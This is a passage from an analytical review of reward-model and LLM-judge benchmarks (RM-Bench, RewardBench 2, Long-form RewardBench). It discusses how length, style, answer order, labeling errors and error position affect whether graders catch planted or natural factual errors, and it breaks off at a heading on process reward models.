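In chat, the corrupted answers in the two detailed styles are about 16% longer than the clean ones. This pushes a reward model that favors length toward the wrong answer in two of the three same-style cells, so its normal accuracy understates how well it responds to the errors. For a model that favors short answers, normal accuracy overstates it. SOLAR had the highest normal accuracy in chat, 82.7%, and some of that may come from length. Its normal accuracy was 52.3% in math, where right and wrong answers are almost equally long. SOLAR may simply have been poor at math, but the chat figure isn't safe evidence that it was the best at noticing false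 statements. The concise cell, where right and wrong answers are both 40 tokens long, is the fairest test of the three, and researchers studying factual errors should report it separately.

The longer corrupted answers also differ from the clean ones by more than a single change. In the Schrödinger's cat item, for example, the corrupted Markdown answer leaves out the Geiger counter and hammer that the clean one describes, and it uses the wrong term three times. RM-Bench has no control edits to show how much of a score change comes from the rewriting rather than the error.

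The style versions differ in content as well as presentation. A concise chat answer is less than an eighth as long as the detailed version, so it must omit most of the information. In the hardest chat comparison, a correct answer of about 40 tokens is compared with a wrong one of almost 500. Someone who asked for an explanation might reasonably prefer the long answer, even with a mistake in it, and the paper reports no human accuracy for these comparisons. Always favoring the correct answer makes sense for a grader that has to enforce accuracy, but some of what the benchmark counts as style bias may be a preference for completeness.

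The effects of Markdown and length are also hard to separate. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the formatting without changing the content, yet the math answers shrank from 720 tokens to 500. Removing formatting symbols explains some of that drop, but probably not all of it, since it is nearly a third of the answer. A reward model that scores the Markdown version higher may therefore be responding to the headings, the extra explanation, or both.

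If GPT-4o cut a 400-token answer down to 40 tokens, it might also drop the planted error, and the supposedly wrong concise answer would then be correct. It isn't clear whether the annotators checked the rewritten versions as well as the originals. Such mistakes would lower easy and normal accuracy but not hard accuracy, because the wrong answer in a hard comparison is never the concise one.

The difference in length varies so much between domains that "hard" describes quite different tests. In code, the concise answers are about three-quarters as long as the Markdown ones, yet Skywork's model had nearly the same hard accuracy there as in chat. This is probably because the model hardly responded to the code errors, so even a slight preference for the more elaborate answer was enough to decide the comparison.

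Features other than length and Markdown can mislead a reward model. Liu and colleagues mention one model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that the three styles don't test.

### What happens when the preference for style is removed

If a reward model's preference for style hides the errors it has detected, removing that preference should raise hard accuracy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried this with Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They first trained an ordinary scalar reward model on about 75,000 public preference pairs and estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss at the three levels of RM-Bench. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones.

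These are the accuracies before and after, averaged over five training runs:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |

Overall, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the midpoint between them stayed at 65%. Normal accuracy fell slightly. The new weights changed how much style affected the model's scores, but its response to errors stayed about the same. Easy accuracy fell because the old model had gotten many of those comparisons right thanks to the correct answer's better presentation.

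The effect is clearest in chat, where easy and hard accuracy ended up almost equal, at about 66%, as we would expect from a model with no overall preference between the styles. Normal accuracy was higher, at 74%, perhaps because the model still preferred one style on some questions and the other on others. Such preferences cancel out on average but still affect individual comparisons between styles. The midpoint rose from 60% to 66%, so in chat the change also gave errors somewhat more influence on the result.

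Almost nothing changed in code. The first model's normal accuracy there was 52%, so it had very little ability to detect the errors, and changing its style preference could not reveal much.

As a side effect, easy accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on safety questions that sound alarming but are harmless. The correct response to these questions is a full answer and the wrong one is usually a short refusal, so a model trained to reward length less is more likely to score the refusal higher. A preference for longer answers is sometimes right, and a general penalty on length removes that preference even where it helps.

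A second set of weights, which treated the domains separately, gave a better balance. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 5.6, and the average rose by 1.7. Wang and colleagues compare this with SteerRM, a method that suppresses a model's internal representations of Markdown formatting without retraining the model. SteerRM's best result in its main setup was almost the same, a gain of 10.3 points on hard comparisons and a loss of 5.5 on easy ones, though on a different reward model.

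These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve elsewhere, since Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first set of weights and 4.3 with the second. The evidence for the trade-off is stronger, because it appeared even on RM-Bench, where the weights were meant to improve scores.

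### Scores from 2025 and 2026

A large rise in hard accuracy with no loss on the other levels would be better evidence that reward models have improved at noticing errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report such a rise. They trained a family of scalar models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million selected preference pairs. The first row of the table shows the strongest earlier scalar model in their comparison:

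| Scalar model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from normal to hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 26.0 | 75.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 23.2 | 74.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 16.3 | 81.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 | 82.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 8.5 | 92.8 |
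| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B (experimental) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.4 | 96.0 |

The last model is an experimental version with extra training data, and its hard accuracy of 93.5% is the highest found for any reward model. Its normal accuracy is 96.9%, only 3.4 points higher, so polished style gives a wrong answer little advantage. Normal accuracy is also far above the 2024 level. A weaker preference for style can't explain that rise, so these models respond to errors more strongly than their predecessors did.

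Style still lowers the accuracy of the smaller models in the family. The version with 0.6 billion parameters scores 23 points lower on hard comparisons than on normal ones. Accuracy also depends on more than size. The two versions with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 26 million pairs but differ by 16 points on hard comparisons. One starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other from Alibaba's Qwen3. Wang and colleagues' unmodified 2026 model, trained on an older public dataset, had an accuracy of 42% on hard comparisons. For developers who train on such data, the hard level remains as difficult as it was in 2024.

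Comparisons with the 2024 tables need care. InternLM2-20B, an older scalar model, had a hard accuracy of 50.7% in the original paper and 62.8% in the 2025 table. If the 129 chat items are a subset of the original 183, the smaller chat set and a different way of combining the safety pairs could account for at most about 4 of those 12 points. The cause of the rest is unclear. But the gap between the leading model of 2024 (46.6%) and the best of 2025 (93.5%) is nearly four times as large as this 12-point difference.

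A benchmark's prompts can also end up in training data. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public test sets, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected their preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, so the scores alone can't rule out some overlap. Their two best models also led the open models on the paper's six other benchmarks, so a problem specific to RM-Bench is less likely to be the main explanation for their scores. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists the same difficulty scores, to the decimal, for two of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, but these appear to be copied and so aren't an independent check.

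Language-model judges have improved too, but comparison tables usually give only their average, not their scores at each of the three difficulty levels. In the 2025 table, GPT-4o averaged 73.1%, and the best judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason before it chooses, averaged 83.9%. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a judge a reusable package of evaluation instructions, reports 91.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, close to the 92.8% of the better-known Llama-based Skywork model. A larger Qwen3.5 model with the same package averaged only 84.2%.

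A judge's average accuracy over the three levels puts a lower limit on its hard accuracy. If the average is 91.5%, the three accuracies add up to 274.5. Easy and normal accuracy can contribute at most 200 of that, so hard accuracy must be at least 74.5%, which is higher than any of the 36 reward models achieved in 2024.

Smaller judges are much less even across domains. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained judges to list the differences between two answers and decide which ones matter before choosing. Their comparison gives averages over the three difficulty levels:

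| Judge | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |

JudgeLRM gets 86% of the math comparisons right but only 54% of the chat comparisons, which contain planted factual errors. Skywork's 2024 scalar model did better in chat (70%) than in math (61%). Like JudgeLRM, GPT-4-Turbo did worse on factual errors than on reasoning errors in the FBI benchmark. Both probably struggle with factual errors because checking facts takes outside knowledge.

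Chen and colleagues call their result the best among open reward models, but their table doesn't include the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose best model of the same size scores 20 points higher on RM-Bench. Scores for commercial judges also vary between papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 61.0% in Chen and colleagues' table and 74.5% in the 2025 table. The two papers may have used different model versions or instructions, and a gap that large makes small differences between judges hard to interpret.

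The hard level is therefore no longer difficult for the best scalar models, though it still is for many small models and those trained on older data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't break their hard scores down by domain, so it is unclear how well the leading models handle planted factual errors. But RM-Bench weights its four domains equally, so the model that averaged 93.5% on the hard level must have scored at least 74% on hard chat comparisons, compared with 34% for the leading model of 2024.

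## RewardBench 2: planted errors compared with errors models make unprompted

RM-Bench has planted errors in its chat questions and natural ones in math and code, so it can't show which kind a reward model catches more easily. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) included both kinds in answers to the same sort of factual question and compared how hard they were to catch. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subsets, with 475 in the factuality subset. Most of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them than on RM-Bench's public questions.

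### Building the factuality items

The answers come from nine language models, ranging from a small Mistral model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some are ordinary answers, while for others the researchers added an instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o judged each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones to make an item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items where it didn't pick the answer GPT-4o had judged accurate. The published breakdown is 213 natural and 269 planted, which adds up to slightly more than 475.

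To plant these errors, the model wrote whole new answers instead of editing existing ones as in FBI. There is therefore no clean copy to compare each flawed answer with, and a lower score may have nothing to do with the error. Not all the errors are subtle. In the paper's sample item, the question is how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One wrong answer gives each Test innings a 90-minute limit, and another includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.

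A reward model gets an item right if it scores the accurate answer above all three others, so chance is 25%. A score of 70% means a pairwise accuracy between 70% and 90%. It is 70% if all three wrong answers outscore the accurate one in every missed item, and 90% if only one does.

### Factuality scores and the other subsets

Three of the other subsets cover math, safety and precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. "Focus" tests whether a model prefers an answer that stays on topic. These are the percentages that Malik and colleagues report for six of the models they tested:

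| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B (judge) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B (scalar) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
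| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar, 2024) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 |

Factuality is harder than safety and focus for all six models, and easier than precise instructions. Its difficulty relative to math varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 14 points higher in math than in factuality, in line with GPT-4-Turbo's results on FBI, while both scalar models score higher in factuality. With 475 items, a score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so LMUnit's lead over Skywork V2 could be due to chance.

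*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still describes the Skywork model as the leader of the benchmark's public ranking. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which gives only overall averages, the Qwen3 version of Skywork V2 scores 78.2%, while the paper's new models of the same size score about 66%. Small models can score close to chance. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports 27.6% on factuality for a conventionally trained reward model with 1.7 billion parameters.

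The newest frontier judges with published factuality scores are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each judge all four answers at once and told it to look for factual errors and unsupported detail. On 300 of the items, GPT-5.4 was right 86.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 86.3%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2025 scored about the same without that instruction.

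Many of the judges' mistakes depended on the order of the answers. When Huang and colleagues combined the verdicts from seven different orders, GPT-5.4 rose to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89.7%. Repeating the question in the same order gave little or no comparable gain. GPT-5.4 could evidently get at least some of the items it had missed right. Order can't affect a scalar model, which scores each answer separately.

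Better instructions can also raise a judge's score. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69.1% on factuality with a plain prompt, 65.0% with a rubric it wrote itself, and 84.4% with a guide developed from 50 sample cases. Fifty cases can't supply the facts needed for hundreds of other questions, so the guide may have helped the judge use knowledge it already had, or helped it recognize what this benchmark's wrong answers tend to look like.

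### Natural errors were harder to catch

Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the factuality subset in which the wrong answers were all natural, all planted, or mixed. Reward models did worst on the all-natural version. The researchers don't report the size of the gap, but they conclude that reward models are good at detecting planted errors. The final subset mixes the two kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items.

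The researchers also compared items whose four answers came from the same model with items that drew on the whole pool. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores under the different methods correlated above 0.85. The paper reports this correlation right after that comparison, so it may not apply to the comparison between natural and planted errors.

If it does, planted errors are a better guide to which reward model is best than to how many errors a model misses. Suppose every reward model scored 15 points lower on natural errors than on planted ones. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, and a developer could safely choose a model using planted errors alone, but would overestimate its accuracy on natural errors by 15 points.

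Even at a correlation of 0.85, the two methods would rank some models differently. If scores are roughly normally distributed, both methods would put two randomly chosen reward models in the same order about 82% of the time. Most reversals would involve models with similar scores, which are often the ones a developer is choosing between. Some would be due to chance, since a score based on about 200 items has a standard error of around 3 points. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page has item-by-item results for 188 models, so anyone who can identify the natural items could calculate the correlation directly.

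The questions themselves may also contribute to the difference in difficulty. A natural item needs three wrong answers from models that weren't told to make errors, so its question is probably hard for language models, whereas a planted item can use an easy question. Reward models are built from similar language models and may well lack the same facts, so they might do worse on natural items even if natural errors were no harder to spot. A fair test would compare natural and planted errors on the same questions, but Malik and colleagues don't describe one.

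### Traces of planting and differences in style

Planted errors are still probably easier to notice than natural ones, even on the same question. As in FBI, a model that plants an error starts from a fact it has learned, and other models have probably learned it too. Natural errors often come from gaps or mistakes in what a model has learned, and the reward model may share them.

Telling a model to make an error can also leave traces in its answer. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to put realistic errors into solutions. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible ones. The "bat-smacking bonus" looks like an implausible error, and a reward model could score it lower for its odd wording alone, without using any facts about cricket. RewardBench 2 at least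 avoids mismatches between edited and original text, because its models wrote each answer from scratch.

Natural errors lack these traces but come with uncontrolled differences in style and content. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork V2 family, and found that they systematically favored or penalized text resembling the style of particular language models. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation reduced its length bias but did not work well for this style bias.

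Malik and colleagues found a related bias when they had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. A reward model built on Llama might therefore prefer a wrong answer because a Llama model wrote it, whether or not it noticed the error. This is less of a concern for RM-Bench's sampled math and code answers, which all come from GPT-4o.

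The comparison between single-model and mixed items suggests that such biases don't dominate the factuality scores. If reward models succeeded mostly by recognizing a strong model's writing, the mixed items should have been easier, but they weren't. The high correlation also makes it unlikely that mixing greatly helped some reward models and hurt others.

We can also check whether factuality scores predict how well a reward model handles natural errors in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 attempts by a small language model at tasks from seven public test sets. All the errors in those attempts were natural. The overall RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, and factuality had the highest correlation of any subset.

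That is good evidence that a test in which some of the errors are planted can measure something useful. But the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The test sets also lean toward math, code and reasoning. The overall score was less predictive on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, so the evidence is weaker for the kind of error the factuality subset is meant to test.

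### Planted errors that match natural ones

One remedy is to make planted errors look more like natural ones. Wu and colleagues came close to this in an experiment on self-correction, but they did not measure reward scores, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

Researchers trained three small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, to solve four-digit multiplications or 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. A fifth of the training solutions contained between one and four planted errors. Each error was followed by a statement admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The researchers designed the errors by studying the mistakes such models actually made.

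To check how closely the planted errors matched natural ones in multiplication, they took 100 natural mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors at the point where each mistake occurred. Depending on the model, 95% to 99% of the natural mistakes appeared token for token among the planted errors.

The trained models still recognized far fewer natural errors:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
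|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. They planted errors at random points, whereas a model makes natural errors where it assigns the wrong step a high probability. The same wrong digit may be harder to recognize in some places than in others.

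A reward model has a different task, since it doesn't have to stop its own work to flag a mistake. The models in this experiment were also tiny, so the size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to reward models. But the experiment shows that planted errors can be much easier to recognize than natural ones, even when they match them almost exactly. The problem may be worst when a reward model shares a base model with the system it grades, because it may miss the same errors that the system tends to make.

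### Errors in the truth labels

Malik and colleagues checked every math item by hand because even the best language models were unreliable at grading them. For factuality, they relied on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only spot-checked examples.

Agreement between two models doesn't rule out a misconception that both share. Claude also only picked the most accurate of four answers, which doesn't establish that the winner is free of errors or that the other three contain any. By discarding disagreements, the researchers probably removed many of the subtlest errors along with the bad labels, so errors in the remaining items may be easier to spot than natural errors usually are.

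Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own score is a reason to be cautious about the labels. The subset includes only items where Claude picked the answer that GPT-4o had labeled accurate. Yet when Malik and colleagues later tested Claude as a judge, it chose that answer only 73.3% of the time. This doesn't mean that 27% of the labels are wrong, because the test asked Claude to find the best answer or rate each one, not to find the most accurate. But Claude's agreement with the labels clearly depends a good deal on how the researchers word the request.

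The wording of the question also affected labels in a larger check. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers to factual questions. Two people who labeled the same 300 answers agreed on roughly nine in ten, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Every automatic method agreed substantially less with the human labels, although the seven judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some judges marked true statements as errors because the short reference answer didn't mention them. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it.

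A complete reference answer makes judges more consistent. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which gives judges community-verified solutions to puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of answers. Opus 4.8 scored Anthropic's models 1.4 points higher than the other two judges did with an earlier, fragmentary set of references, and 0.3 points higher with the better ones. RewardBench 2's labelers had no reference answers, and GPT-4o labeled some answers that it had written itself.

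GPT-4o's role could also favor reward models trained on its judgments. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of preferences, Tulu and Skywork. GPT-4o had made the choices in Tulu, and reward models trained on it scored 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than those trained on Skywork. The Tulu data may teach more about accuracy, but those reward models may also have learned GPT-4o's particular mistakes, and they would score higher for repeating any that Claude didn't catch.

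Random labeling errors would mostly lower a perfect grader's score and shrink the gaps between models. Errors that follow GPT-4o's beliefs could change the ranking. Both kinds of error matter more as scores rise. With seven orders, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the label on only 26 of 300 items, and people would have to check the facts in those 26 to know whether GPT-5.4 or the label was wrong.

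## One false statement in a long answer: the effect of length and position

Most tests of reward models use short answers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, counted an average of 312 tokens per answer in RewardBench 2 and 194 in MT-Bench. But people also ask language models for reports of several thousand words, where one false sentence is a much smaller part of the text. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested whether graders still respond to such a sentence and whether its position matters. They call this a needle-in-a-haystack test because the false statement is placed in a long, otherwise unchanged answer.

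### How the test hides a false statement

Huang and colleagues picked 100 instructions at random from their benchmark, leaving out the reasoning questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 answered each one at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (roughly 750 to 6,000 English words). GPT-4o then wrote a false statement to fit the surrounding passage. The researchers inserted it into one copy of the answer and put a similar but true statement at the same place in the other copy. The other half of the test measures safety, using harmful phrases instead of false statements.

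The true statement is a control edit, so a grader can't pick the right copy just because the other one has an extra sentence. This control is especially important for studying position, because an added sentence might stand out more in a conclusion than in the middle of a list. Without the true counterpart, that effect would look like a difference in how well graders detect errors.

An 8,000-token answer probably also contains some of Gemini's own errors, but both copies share them. The researchers know which copy in each needle pair they corrupted, so Chen and colleagues' criticism of Long-form RewardBench, that a language-model judge produced most of its labels, doesn't apply to these pairs. The labels still depend on GPT-4o getting its facts right, and the description of the test mentions no human check. GPT-4o was also one of the two graders, so it may have had an advantage in spotting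 errors it had written.

### One error per pair

The paper sets the number of insertions at one per thousand tokens to keep the density of inserted content constant. Read literally, this rule would put one false statement into a 1,000-token answer and eight into an 8,000-token answer, so the number of errors would rise with length.

The size of the dataset suggests otherwise. If all the insertions for an answer went into the same copy, 100 instructions at eight lengths would make 800 pairs in each half of the test, or 1,600 in total. The paper reports 7,200, which is the number we get if every insertion has its own pair:

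100 × 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 7,200

Each pair almost certainly contains one error, with more possible positions for it in longer answers, although the wording leaves some doubt. Huang and colleagues report accuracy by the position of the error, and an answer with eight errors spread through it would have no single position. If this reading is right, the factual half has 3,600 pairs, with 100 for each combination of length and position. An accuracy of 75% on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between individual combinations could be due to chance.

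### A judge and a scalar model compared

The two graders, both from 2024, are GPT-4o, used as a judge, and version 0.2 of the Skywork scalar model that led RM-Bench that year. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the answers got longer. It was also less accurate when the error was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end. Length affected the Skywork model less, but it was more accurate when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues describe these patterns for the factual and safety halves together and don't give figures for them in their discussion.

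GPT-4o may miss more errors in longer answers partly because more of those errors are in the middle. A 1,000-token answer has one slot for the error and a 2,000-token answer has two, so neither has a middle slot. In an 8,000-token answer, six of the eight slots are between the first and the last. A judge that caught 90% of errors in the first and last slots and 70% of those in between, regardless of length, would average 90% for the two shortest lengths and 75% for the longest. Comparing only errors in the first slot across all the lengths would help separate the effect of length from that of position.

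GPT-4o may also have had to read more text at once than the scalar model. In the main benchmark, it scored 60.9% when it chose among answers shown together but 41.1% when it graded them separately, because it often gave two answers the same grade and ties counted as failures. The paper's main results for judges therefore use the first method. If the needle test did too, GPT-4o had up to 16,000 tokens of answers in one prompt, while the scalar model processed each answer separately.

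Huang and colleagues compare GPT-4o's weakness in the middle of an answer to language models' known tendency to make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. Side-by-side grading would also complicate this explanation, because the end of the first answer would then be near the middle of the input, and the tendency alone wouldn't make errors there easy to catch.

Training on longer answers may help judges. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each. Scalar models scored about the same on the benchmark regardless of which group they were trained on, while judges tended to score higher after training on longer answers. The experiment measured overall benchmark accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the judges got better at finding a single false statement.

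### Why the scalar model may do better on late errors

Huang and colleagues suggest that the late-position effect comes from training. Both inputs in a training pair begin with the same instruction and differ only in the answer, so the model may learn to concentrate on the later part of the input. This hypothesis fits the result only loosely, because the two answers usually differ from the first few words. Training on such pairs could teach a model to focus on the answer more than the instruction, but it is less clear why the model would favor the end of the answer over its beginning.

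Researchers could test this by training two copies of a scalar model. One would learn from pairs of answers that start the same and differ near the end, and the other from pairs that differ early and end the same. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy should do equally well on early and late errors, or even better on early ones.

Another possible cause is the error's distance from the end of the answer. Scalar models usually compute the score from the last token, so an early error has to influence a representation thousands of tokens later. If distance were the whole explanation, average accuracy should fall in longer answers, where more of the errors are far from the end. The Skywork model's stability is limited evidence against distance being the whole explanation, since the paper claims only that the model was more robust to length than GPT-4o.

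The amount of text before the error may also matter, because a later false statement has more earlier text to contradict. *C2-Faith* offers some support for this idea. It replaced one step in a mathematical solution with an illogical one and showed judges only the steps up to that point, so the error always came last and its distance from the end couldn't affect the results. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more of the errors when the replaced step came later in the solution, while DeepSeek-V3.1's detection rate stayed fairly flat. But the paper doesn't break down false alarms by position, so GPT-4.1 and o4-mini may just have been more suspicious of later steps.

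Adding the same harmless paragraphs to the end of both copies is a simple way to separate these explanations, because it moves the error away from the end without changing the text before it. A drop in accuracy would mean that position itself matters, while unchanged accuracy would make the preceding text a more likely explanation.

Researchers could also follow the score through the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compares the reward at successive points in an answer with the final score. Doing this for both copies of a needle pair could show whether a gap between their scores opens at the false statement and later shrinks, or never opens. The last token would need separate treatment because the score often jumps there.

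A third approach uses gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to a small change in each token's representation. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses them to decide how much weight each token gets in training. In one answer that wrongly listed "Tap water" as rainforest precipitation, the word "water" received a high weight. Putting the same wrong word at different places in a long answer would show whether the reward model is more sensitive to it near the end.

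### Later evidence on position and length

The needle results may not hold for reasoning errors. Huang and colleagues left reasoning questions out of the needle test because an inserted error would disrupt the logic of the solution. In their main benchmark, the Skywork model beat GPT-4o by 9 to 17 points in the four other categories but trailed it on reasoning (68.6% to 73.1%). *LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026), which covers medical, legal and academic-review material, reports that leading judges have difficulty with subtle reasoning errors in long contexts.

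The 2026 evidence on position comes from tasks somewhat different from the needle test. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divides financial documents into three parts and reports that models find errors best in the last part and worst in the middle. That matches GPT-4o's pattern in the needle test, but the models include small ones such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest judges. In *LongNovel* (2026), models check summaries of novels for false claims. Most, including commercial models, did noticeably worse when the summary came at the beginning of the prompt. A judge's result may therefore depend on where the answer is in the prompt, as well as where the error is in the answer.

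Longer answers aren't always harder to judge. Chen and colleagues compared the verdicts of four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, with those of experts on texts that average more than 9,000 tokens. They split each of six datasets into four groups by length. Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, long analyses and one of two sets of research reports. For the other set, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group, and some judges did better on longer creative writing. These texts differ in much more than length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length as a needle test can.

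A lack of knowledge can reduce judges' accuracy more than length does. The four judges had to decide whether the final answer in each of the long analyses was correct. They were right 53% to 62% of the time without a reference answer and 82% to 89% of the time with one, although the analyses were just as long. Part of the gain may arise because a judge with the reference can check the last line and ignore most of the reasoning.

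Judges can also overlook a mistake that runs through an entire answer. Chen and colleagues describe a request about Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data between programs. The answer, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly discusses a different streaming method. Qwen3-Max treated the two methods as the same and scored the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

When some judges compare two long texts side by side, their choice depends heavily on the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-5.2 changed its choice in 46% of creative-writing pairs and 56% of medical-review pairs, compared with 11% and 23% for Kimi-K2.6. These order effects pull accuracy toward 50%, so if they grow with length, they could produce a decline like GPT-4o's.

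Accuracy can fall much further when a model has many documents to check. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro looked for errors planted in 60 documents. It found 50% of them when given one document at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that weren't there. The model apparently didn't process all the text in the large batches, so this may be a different problem from missing one sentence in a long answer. *LongRM* (2025) reports that strong reward models, even some with 70 billion parameters, fall below 50% accuracy once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens. That context includes source material as well as the answers, so the models have to find the relevant passage before they can check a claim.

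Longer text also gives a judge more opportunities for false alarms. The judges in *C2-Faith* checked either a single step, with the steps before it as context, or a whole solution:

| Judge | Errors caught, single step | False alarms, single step | Errors caught, whole solution | False alarms, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
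| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The high catch rates for whole solutions are misleading, because any reported error counts as a catch. The judges identified the step containing the error in only 56% to 68% of solutions. False alarms should rise somewhat with length. If GPT-4.1 had an independent 11.4% chance of flagging each sound step, it would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of 13-step solutions, the median length. A judge that grades long answers one at a time may raise false alarms about both the clean and the corrupted copy, which makes the effect of one planted error harder to detect.

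People also reject wrong answers less often at some lengths. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer from a language model if it was medium-length, 31% if it was long and 25% if it was short. The researchers grouped the answers by word count, so differences in content could explain some of the gap. If people who compare answers for training data miss errors in the same way, their choices will give a reward model less information about errors in long answers than in medium-length ones.

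## Logical flaws in mathematical solutions scored step by step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but to rank solutions, developers need a single score for each one. Depending on how they combine the step scores, the same flaw can lower the overall score a lot or barely at all.

### From step scores to a solution score

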